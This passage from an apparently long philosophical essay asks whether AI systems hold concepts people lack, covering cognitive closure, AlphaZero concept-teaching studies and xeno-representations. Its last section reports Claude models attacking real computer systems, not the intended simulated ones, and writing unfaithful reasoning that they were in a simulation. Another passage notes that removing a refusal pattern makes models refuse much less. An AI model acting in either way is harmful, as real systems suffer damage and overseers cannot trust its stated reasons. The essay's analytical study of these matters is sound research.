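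Only the larger working memory supports Deutsch's argument, and even that may not be enough. On Edward's reading of Nagel, a person whose faculties improved dramatically would no longer be one of "us", so what she came to understand could still be beyond us.

### Minds built to miss some answers

Some philosophers think the structure of the human mind puts certain answers permanently out of reach. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) discusses three of these philosophers: Jerry Fodor, Noam Chomsky and Colin McGinn.

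Fodor held that every finite mind has a built-in structure that restricts what it can represent. He concluded that there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think", and he called the idea of a mind without such limits "just incoherent". This fits his view that nobody can learn a concept that her existing concepts can't express. If he was right about that, we can never grasp what our inborn concepts can't express.

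Chomsky, a linguist, distinguishes problems, which people can in principle solve, from mysteries, which they can't. He thinks humans have a "science forming faculty", a set of mental abilities that lets them do science and limits the theories they can find. He considers such limits a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology, since the brain is an organ like any other.

McGinn introduced the term "cognitive closure". *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) quotes his definition: a type of mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't enable it to grasp that property or theory. He believes that people understand things by breaking them into basic elements and finding laws for how the elements combine. Physicists explain the pressure of a gas this way, by the molecules striking the walls of its container. McGinn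 thinks that nobody could explain consciousness this way from the parts of a brain, and that it has a natural explanation humans can't reach.

All three views are compatible with the universality of computers. A program with a fixed stock of concepts would be closed to every other concept, however versatile the machine it ran on. But Fodor is too quick to infer limits from structure. A universal computer has a fixed structure, yet given enough memory it can calculate anything another computer can. Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals may be like adding machines and people like universal computers. This shows that the idea of a finite mind without fixed limits is coherent, but not that people have such minds.

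### Picturing and representing

Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn confuses being unable to find the true theory of something with being unable to make intuitive sense of it. McGinn concludes that people cannot find the true theory of consciousness, but his evidence is that the "head spins" when they think about the problem. People could find the theory, test it and use it even if it never made intuitive sense to them.

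Boudry and colleagues give the example of a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Nobody can picture a tesseract the way people picture a cube, but people can easily count its corners. A cube is two squares with their matching corners joined, so it has eight corners. A tesseract is two cubes joined in the same way, so it has sixteen. It has 32 edges, 12 from each cube and 8 that join them.

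Quantum mechanics, unlike a tesseract, describes the actual world. In quantum mechanics, each route a particle can take has an amplitude, a number that can be negative or contain √−1. Physicists add the amplitudes, then square the size of the total to get a probability. Suppose a particle of light can reach a detector by two routes, and gets there a quarter of the time when only one is open. Adding the probabilities would give one half when both are open, but adding the amplitudes can give a different result. If the amplitudes are ½ and ½, the probability is (½ + ½)² = 1. If they are ½ and −½, it is (½ − ½)² = 0, so the light sometimes reaches the detector when only one route is open but never when both are.

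Anyone can do these sums, and the theory's predictions are extremely accurate. But nobody has a picture that would lead us to expect this, and the physicist Richard Feynman said that nobody understands quantum mechanics. Boudry and colleagues ask whether McGinn and Chomsky would say that people are closed to the quantum world. If so, closure is compatible with very successful science. If not, feeling bewildered by consciousness is weak evidence that we are closed to it.

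This is a good reply to McGinn, but being able to use a theory isn't always understanding it. A student who only does the calculations resembles the chess clerk. Boudry and colleagues say that a beginner has to trust the mathematics even for trivial results. An expert can often tell that a conclusion is wrong before she can say why, and can roughly estimate a result, partly by comparison with ordinary waves. She can apply the concept of an amplitude to new cases and reason with it, so by any reasonable test she has the concept, whether or not she can picture anything. Mathematicians used √−1 in much the same way for two centuries before they found a good picture of it.

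Quantum mechanics therefore shows that people can understand a theory they can't picture, but not that they could understand every theory they might one day have. A machine might write a theory of consciousness that predicted everything correctly but was too long for anyone to develop a feel for. Scientists could then represent consciousness accurately, but Deutsch would say they still had no explanation of it.

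Boudry and colleagues doubt that science will ever come to a sudden stop. If there is a limit, they expect each advance to take more effort than the last. They imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and reported that humans, having evolved among slow, medium-sized objects, would never understand curved space-time. The aliens would have been wrong, although human biology has hardly changed since. Boudry and colleagues say that McGinn would have to show that no possible combination of mathematics, computers and cooperating minds could ever help. That is a heavy burden of proof, and Deutsch takes on a similar one when he says that there can be no permanent limit. Boudry and colleagues are more cautious than Deutsch and accept that people may never fully comprehend some theories.

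### Who would do the understanding

Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, but Boudry and colleagues say that the scientific community does. Searle would object, as he did to the systems reply, but a critic can agree with him about the operator without agreeing with him about the system. The plausibility of the claim that people can understand anything depends on one's views about both the operator and the system.

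| Does the operator understand? | Does the system understand? | What a person gains by running a superior mind's program | Could a machine understand what people can't? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No understanding of its thoughts | No, if it only runs a program |
| No | Yes | No understanding of its thoughts | Possibly |
| Yes | Yes | Understanding of whatever it understands | No, given enough paper and time |

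If Searle is right that running a program never produces any understanding, computers will never understand anything people can't. Deutsch agrees with part of this conclusion but rejects the reason for it, since he thinks the brain is itself a computer. Searle's view also leaves open the possibility that living aliens with different brains could understand things people can't.

Someone who thinks that the operator understands can accept the argument from the notebook. Levesque comes close to this view, because he thinks that anyone who memorised a rulebook of realistic size would have learned the skill. But this view implies that a person can understand an alien's thoughts about something without being able to recognise that thing or say anything about it in his own language. This makes the claim that people can understand anything easier to defend but much less interesting.

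If only the system might understand, as some critics think, then being able to run any program shows only that a person could take part in a process that understood something, as a processor does. One could reply that "a person" includes the notebook, but then the man in the Chinese room would understand Chinese at work and stop understanding it when he went home without it.

These critics can still accept Deutsch's conjecture, because a system that understood something could try to teach it to the operator. Egan's aliens would also be talking to us, which gives us a better chance of understanding them than working through their program by hand. We could ask questions, and they could look for examples that connect with what we already know. Our understanding them would depend on their finding an explanation short enough for a human mind to hold all at once.

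## Evidence on whether AI systems have concepts that people lack

Machines beat the best human players at chess and Go, sometimes with moves that surprise people watching. The most famous is the 37th move of the second game that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) suggest that AlphaGo may have recognised a general pattern that human players had never thought of, and say that nobody has yet understood it.

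A surprising move is weak evidence that a program has a new concept, because it can find such a move by searching further ahead than people can, using only concepts people already have. The chess clerk, for example, forces a zugzwang by searching ahead, without having the concept of zugzwang. Researchers therefore need to identify something inside the program that guides its play in many positions, and then test whether people have it too.

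### Three claims and the evidence each would need

The claim that a machine has a concept people lack may mean only that nobody has learned it yet, just as nobody in 1500 had learned to calculate with √−1. A stronger claim is that people could learn the concept only with great effort, such as years of study by experts. The strongest claim is that the concept is alien, meaning that the machine uses it but nobody could ever put it adequately into human terms or learn to think with it.

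If experts could be taught a concept, that would be good evidence that people merely hadn't learned it. The experts would have to do badly on examples of the concept before the lesson and better on new examples afterwards. They should also improve more than experts who had a different lesson. To show that a concept takes great effort to learn, researchers would have to measure the effort, for instance by finding that people fail after a week of teaching but succeed after a year.

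A failed lesson can't show that a concept is alien, because the pupils might need more time, a better teacher or an idea that nobody has had yet, as people once needed a picture to make sense of √−1. A good case for an alien concept would also need a reason why every lesson must fail, such as a proof that any accurate description of the concept is far too long for a person to hold in mind. The claim is much easier to refute, since one person who learns the concept is enough.

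Researchers in this field use "concept" to mean, roughly, a pattern in a network's activity that carries information and affects what the network does. A machine can have a concept in this sense whether or not it understands anything. Searle could accept all the results below and still say that nobody understood the new chess ideas until a person learned them.

### Searching AlphaZero for new chess concepts

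AlphaZero, a program made by the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that the program's network still developed strong counterparts to many human chess concepts during training.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players don't have. They reported the work in a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, and a 2025 journal article, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and free of irrelevant detail. Their test is whether it can be taught to another player or program.

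AlphaZero chooses moves with a neural network and a search. The network turns a position into a long list of numbers at each layer, then outputs suggested moves and an estimate of who is winning. The search uses these outputs to explore possible lines of play. Schut and colleagues compared the line AlphaZero preferred with lines it had explored and rejected, and looked for a simple difference in the network's lists of numbers.

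Suppose a layer had only three numbers, which are (2, 5, 1) after a move in the preferred line and (2, 1, 4) after the corresponding move in a rejected line. The method looks for weights that give the preferred line a higher total. The weights (0, 1, 0) work, giving 5 against 1. The weights (0, 1, −1) also work, giving 4 against −3, but the method keeps the sum of the weights' absolute values as small as possible so that most weights are zero. The same weights have to work at every step of the line, and against several rejected lines that branch off at different points. For plans meant to prevent something, the preferred line has to score lower than the rejected ones.

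Treating each set of weights as a candidate concept assumes that the network stores a concept as a weighted sum of its numbers. Schut and colleagues note that other researchers have found many concepts this way, but accept that their own method would miss any stored differently.

The researchers chose which layers to search by comparing AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. They ran positions from both through the network and counted the independent patterns in the resulting lists of numbers, leaving out any list that could be produced by adding and scaling the others. In layer 19, the grandmasters' games gave 7,857 patterns and AlphaZero's gave 8,269. In layer 23, the figures were 6,544 and 6,771. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games don't, but the evidence is weak because the network was trained only on AlphaZero's kind of game.

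### Which candidates were new and teachable

Schut and colleagues chose positions from AlphaZero's games where two late versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by only 75 rating points, so the difference between them was probably something AlphaZero learned late in its training.

They then tested whether they could teach each candidate concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. For each concept, they collected positions that illustrated it and chose as the student the latest version that agreed with the finished program on fewer than a fifth of them. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they repeated the training with random positions from AlphaZero's games. The student learned much more from the positions that illustrated a concept. After 50 passes through a small set of them, it played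 such positions as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. Selecting for teachability removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

To test for novelty, the researchers tried to rebuild each remaining set of weights from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns came closer for every number of patterns they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates. Out of every thousand original candidates, 17 or 18 would have passed both tests.

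The novelty test can show that a pattern is missing from the games grandmasters have played, but not that grandmasters don't know it, because they know ideas they seldom get to use and others they have considered and rejected. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a concept they count as new may be closely related to familiar ones, such as sacrificing a piece for a long-term advantage. They argue that it can still be new if it applies a familiar idea in positions where people wouldn't think of it.

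### Teaching four grandmasters

Four top grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each received four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, and no two players had the same concepts. They first tried to find the best move in each position, then studied the same positions alongside the lines AlphaZero had calculated, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

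| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

(The journal article prints the last player's second score as 7 out of 15, but the gains it reports fit 7 out of 16.)

In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to put White's bishop on a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero, playing White, first puts it where Black will want to chase it away with a pawn, then retreats it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king, so the detour is useful even though it looks like a waste of time. Four moves later, White can give up the queen, usually counted as nine points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. White then has the better game, but would be losing if the pawn had not advanced.

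In another puzzle for the same concept, a queen move prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The grandmaster missed both ideas and, when asked for comments, called the queen move "useful" but the plan behind it "not natural". The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from none out of four to two out of four.

Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. They describe the concept loosely, as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends. They also compare it with concepts people have already labelled and find links with gaining space and with recapturing pieces. By the end of the study, nobody could explain the concept well, but a player could sometimes apply it to a new position, which means the player had partly acquired the concept if having one comes in degrees.

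### How much the scores show

All four players improved, but luck could easily explain some of the improvement. If each player had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would have done better in one out of sixteen such studies. Schut and colleagues also divided the puzzles for each concept at random between the two tests. The puzzles varied in difficulty and each test had only four, so an easy set could make a large difference.

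The reported average gain is 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error estimates how far an average might be off by chance, and this one looks too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. For any changes that fit this pattern and add up to 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3, which puts the gain less than three standard errors above zero. The gain would still be statistically significant if the standard error is near that minimum, but the scores for the 13 concepts came from only four people, so they aren't 13 independent pieces of evidence.

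The lack of a comparison group for the grandmasters matters more. Schut and colleagues trained the student network on random positions as well as positions that illustrated a concept, so they could separate what it learned about the concept from what it learned about chess in general. The grandmasters, though, may have learned only that the answers would be strange. Schut and colleagues reply that top players look for hidden ideas anyway. This is true, but a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions could still have taught them which kinds of hidden idea the program tends to use. For example, it gives less weight to material than people do and more readily switches its attack from one side of the board to the other. A player who noticed this would do better on many of the puzzles without having learned any particular concept.

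A stronger study would use a larger group of players. It would give half of them puzzles for one concept and the other half equally surprising AlphaZero moves that don't share a concept, then test everyone on puzzles for the first half's concept. Schut and colleagues fairly call their study a proof of concept. The most likely explanation of the scores is that the players learned something new from AlphaZero, though perhaps not the separate concepts the researchers found.

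### Why a successful lesson doesn't reveal an alien concept

Even if a larger study confirmed all of this, it would support only the claim that AlphaZero has concepts people haven't learned yet. The players improved, so whatever they learned can't be beyond human understanding. Hewitt and colleagues call the concepts "alien, but learnable", and by "alien" they mean unfamiliar.

The method was also unlikely to find a concept that people can't learn, because it discarded almost everything that a weaker network couldn't learn quickly. That network had the same design as its teacher, though, so a concept it learned might still be beyond people. This may be true of some of the five concepts on which the human players did no better. But those players had limited time and only four examples of each concept, which is far too little to show that nobody could learn them.

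The study also provides little evidence of how much effort it takes to learn the concepts. Schut and colleagues chose world champions because they thought only people at the limit of human knowledge would be ready for them. They may be right, but they didn't try to teach weaker players or measure how long anyone would need. They suggest that more time might have led to deeper insights.

### New words for what a machine does

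Schut and colleagues taught AlphaZero's concepts through examples, which avoided the problem of naming them. Hewitt and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the AlphaZero study, think that people will also need new words. Researchers tend to label what they find in a network with the nearest English word. For example, they may call a signal "sentiment" because it mostly matches whether a text is positive or negative. They may then forget that it could differ from human ideas of sentiment in ways they haven't examined, and a new word would remind them of this.

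The researchers add a word to a language model's vocabulary and adjust only that word's vector, the list of numbers by which the model stores it. The rest of the model stays the same, so the model behaves exactly as before unless someone uses the word.

In one experiment, researchers made a word for answers that are good by the scoring of Google's model Gemma. They had Gemma write and score several answers to each of many instructions, and kept the answers with the highest and lowest scores. They then adjusted the word's vector so that using the word to ask for an answer made high-scoring answers more likely. They write the word as "good" with a small *m*, for "machine".

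To test it, they collected 50 answers to requests for something "extremely good" in this sense and 50 for something "extremely not good", and had Gemma score them all. The averages were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5. The gap is modest, partly because Gemma gives most answers a 4, but the word worked in combinations the researchers hadn't trained. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe, the "extremely good" version was enthusiastic and richly worded, while the "extremely not good" version was a refusal that warned about hazardous ingredients. Refusals were often among the answers Gemma had scored lowest.

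In the other two experiments, the researchers taught the model words for concepts they already had. In one, they asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20 per cent chance of including a randomly chosen number. Ten random guesses would include it 69 per cent of the time. Giving Gemma a new word for variety made its guesses much more varied. The researchers knew what they wanted this word to mean and could check whether the model used it properly, whereas with Gemma's "good", the model already had the standard and people were supposed to learn it.

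### Whether someone who uses the word has the concept

A person could use Gemma's "good" every day without learning what it means. She would type it in and get enthusiastic recipes, much as the tourist in Prague ordered "kachna" and got duck. In Recanati's terms, she has a deferential concept, which lets her wonder about Gemma's standards and ask for answers that meet them. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept doesn't guarantee understanding it.

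Whether she has the concept depends on what she can do without the model. An examiner could show her two new answers and ask which one Gemma would score higher, and why. If she kept choosing correctly and could explain that Gemma scores refusals lower and rich language higher, she would have learned at least part of its standard. The experiment showed that the word changes what the model writes, but it didn't test whether people can learn the concept from the word, because Gemma did all the scoring.

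The word could help her learn by giving her an easy way to produce examples. She could ask for a "good" poem, a "not good" apology and a "good" answer that is short, and see what changes. Like Bombelli, and unlike Searle's operator, she would be free to explore, and the answers would be about things she already knows.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing language may be able to describe any machine concept, but the description would be long and clumsy, like having to describe a house every time one wanted to mention it. Despite their paper's title, they argue that people need short words to think and talk efficiently about machines, not that machines have alien concepts. That is sensible, although people can manage without such words, as chess players did for centuries before they had a word for zugzwang.

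### Machines as teachers

Schut and colleagues want people to treat AI systems as teachers and demand that they explain the principles behind their decisions. AlphaZero was a limited teacher because the grandmasters could only read the lines it had calculated. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero replies. This could show players what is wrong with the plan they preferred, which would help them learn what a concept excludes as well as what it covers.

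A language model could go further and answer questions in English, like the aliens Egan hoped to talk to. But it could also give a convincing explanation that had little to do with how it reached its answer. People do this too, as Hewitt and colleagues note, and listeners often accept such explanations because they can't check them. Testing a pupil is therefore a better measure of teaching than judging the explanation. If she improves more on new problems than someone who had a different lesson, the model has taught her something useful, even if it described its own workings inaccurately.

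### Finding a representation without knowing what it means

The grandmasters' puzzles show that researchers can find and use a pattern in a network before anyone can say what it means. Pierucci and colleagues, who argued that neural networks could contain more distinctions than people can describe, want to build a research programme on this. They want to know whether a language model uses distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, which they call xeno-representations. They set aside other ways a machine might seem alien, such as having unusual goals or proposing ideas that people are unlikely to think of but can easily follow.

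Researchers can study such a distinction by experiment. They first look for a pattern that recurs across many prompts, then strengthen or suppress it and measure how the model's output changes. To check that the change isn't just the result of disturbing the network, they compare it with the effect of random disturbances of the same size. They also repeat the test on new data, since searching through enough patterns will turn up some that seem to have effects.

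Other researchers have done this with a pattern linked to refusing requests. Strengthening it makes a model refuse more often, and removing it makes the model refuse much less. People already had a word for that behaviour, but Pierucci and colleagues point out that the same experiments could work on a pattern with no known meaning if it has consistent, measurable effects. Such a pattern would be a candidate for a concept that people lack if it stayed stable while every description of it was poor or kept changing.

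Pierucci and colleagues imagine a single pattern that responds to a deceptive promise, a piece of music that avoids its expected ending, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late instruction that changes the result of a computer program. People can see that each case upsets an expectation, but the model might be grouping them by something more exact. They describe these examples as hypothetical and don't demonstrate an actual case of such a pattern.

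If researchers did find such a pattern, they would have trouble showing that it stood for one unfamiliar concept. Networks can store several features in overlapping patterns, so the pattern might combine a few familiar but largely unrelated concepts. No single description would then fit, even though the pattern held nothing new to learn. Researchers might also have missed the right description. If they studied a few hundred cases, as chess players study puzzles, they might learn to predict what the pattern would respond to next and later work out how to explain it.

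The definition of a xeno-representation depends on the concepts people have now, so it doesn't distinguish concepts people haven't learned yet from concepts they could never learn. Pierucci and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an "echoid", which makes words far apart in a text more likely to share a feature of their spelling. They say that people could describe it completely. It is an odd thing for a model to track, but anyone can learn it from one sentence. Showing that people could never learn a confirmed xeno-representation would therefore take further evidence.

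### Reasons to expect shared concepts

Language models learn mainly from human text and human judgements. This training strongly favours human categories, because they help a model predict what people will write. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, but argue that not every useful distinction in a model has to be a human one. That is reasonable, since a model could find regularities in people's writing that no reader has noticed.

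Researchers have mostly found familiar concepts inside models. Pierucci and colleagues think this may be because researchers mostly look for familiar ones. A common method is to collect examples of something, such as true and false sentences, and look for a pattern that separates them. This can't find anything the researchers didn't already have in mind. Other methods start without labels, but people often judge the results by whether they can label them. These limits are a good reason not to conclude that models have no concepts that people lack, though they aren't evidence that such concepts exist.

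The human concepts found in AlphaZero are more informative in one respect, because AlphaZero didn't learn from people. It probably arrived at ideas similar to human players' because it was playing the same game. But McGrath and colleagues were also looking for known concepts, so we can't infer from their results what share of AlphaZero's concepts people have.

In 2024, Huh and colleagues made a more general proposal, the Platonic representation hypothesis. As Pierucci and colleagues describe it, models tend towards the same statistical picture of reality as they become more capable, even if they learn from different kinds of data and for different purposes. For example, a model trained on photographs and one trained on text might arrange animals in much the same way. If learning about the same world leads every good learner towards the same arrangement, people may share it too.

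In 2026 Gröger, Wen and Brbić re-examined the evidence, correcting for the effect of model size on measures of similarity. They found much weaker support for overall convergence, but models still agreed about local neighbourhoods, meaning which things are most similar to a given thing. For example, two models might agree that a horse's nearest neighbours are donkeys and zebras, but disagree about how far horses are from bicycles. Gröger and colleagues call their revised version the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

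Local agreement between models is still evidence of shared structure, and we would expect it if models learn many of the same ordinary categories. Neither hypothesis rules out concepts that people lack. Two models could both learn a distinction that no person has thought of, and their agreement would be evidence that the distinction was real and useful. Researchers would have to compare a model with people to show that people share its concepts.

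### What a model can put into words

Research by Gurnee and colleagues from July 2026 bears on how much of a model's activity connects with language. According to Pierucci and colleagues, Gurnee's team used a method called the Jacobian lens to find internal patterns that make particular words more likely later in the model's output. Gurnee's team calls the collection of these patterns the J-space and describes it as a kind of global workspace, a term from theories of the mind for a place where information becomes available for many uses, including speech.

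This lets researchers read some of what a model is processing before it writes anything, and it counts against the idea that a model's inner workings have nothing to do with human words. But the J-space is only part of the model's activity. The rest could include concepts that people lack, though much of it could be ordinary. A pattern that doesn't lead to any particular word might track grammar, or be one step in a calculation that researchers could explain.

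In another method, one network describes a model's internal state in English and a second network rebuilds the state from the description. The closer the copy is to the original, the more of the state the description captured. This comes nearer to measuring what words leave out, but a copy could also be poor because the description was short or either network performed badly. Much of what is lost may also be fine detail rather than concepts people lack. A description of a face leaves out most of what a photograph would show, even though people can conceive of every feature in the photograph.

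These findings make it likely that people and models share many concepts, and the AlphaZero study makes it fairly likely that machines have some that people lack but could learn. None of the findings shows that any concept takes great effort to learn or provides evidence that alien concepts exist.

### Judging a machine's reasoning in human terms

People who check AI systems for dangerous behaviour use categories such as deception, obedience and self-preservation. These categories can describe what a system does and still be a poor guide to why. In 2026 Anthropic investigated cases in which its Claude models were meant to attack simulated computer systems, but a mistake in the set-up had let them reach real ones. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When the investigators made it clearer that the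 systems were real, the attacks didn't reliably stop. Anthropic warned against inferring what the model believed from what it had written.

Pierucci and colleagues say this doesn't show that Claude had a xeno-representation. A familiar explanation may be enough. For example, the model may have favoured whatever conclusion let it continue with the task. But asking whether the model believed the systems were real assumes that something inside it works enough like a belief for the question to have an answer.

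Investigators can sometimes use a pattern without interpreting it. If a pattern regularly came before attacks, they could set off an alarm whenever it appeared, even if nobody knew what it meant. They would be like the clerk who correctly marks every zugzwang with a dotted circle. Such an alarm might be enough to stop a dangerous action, but anyone deciding whether a system had a good reason for what it did needs to understand the reason.
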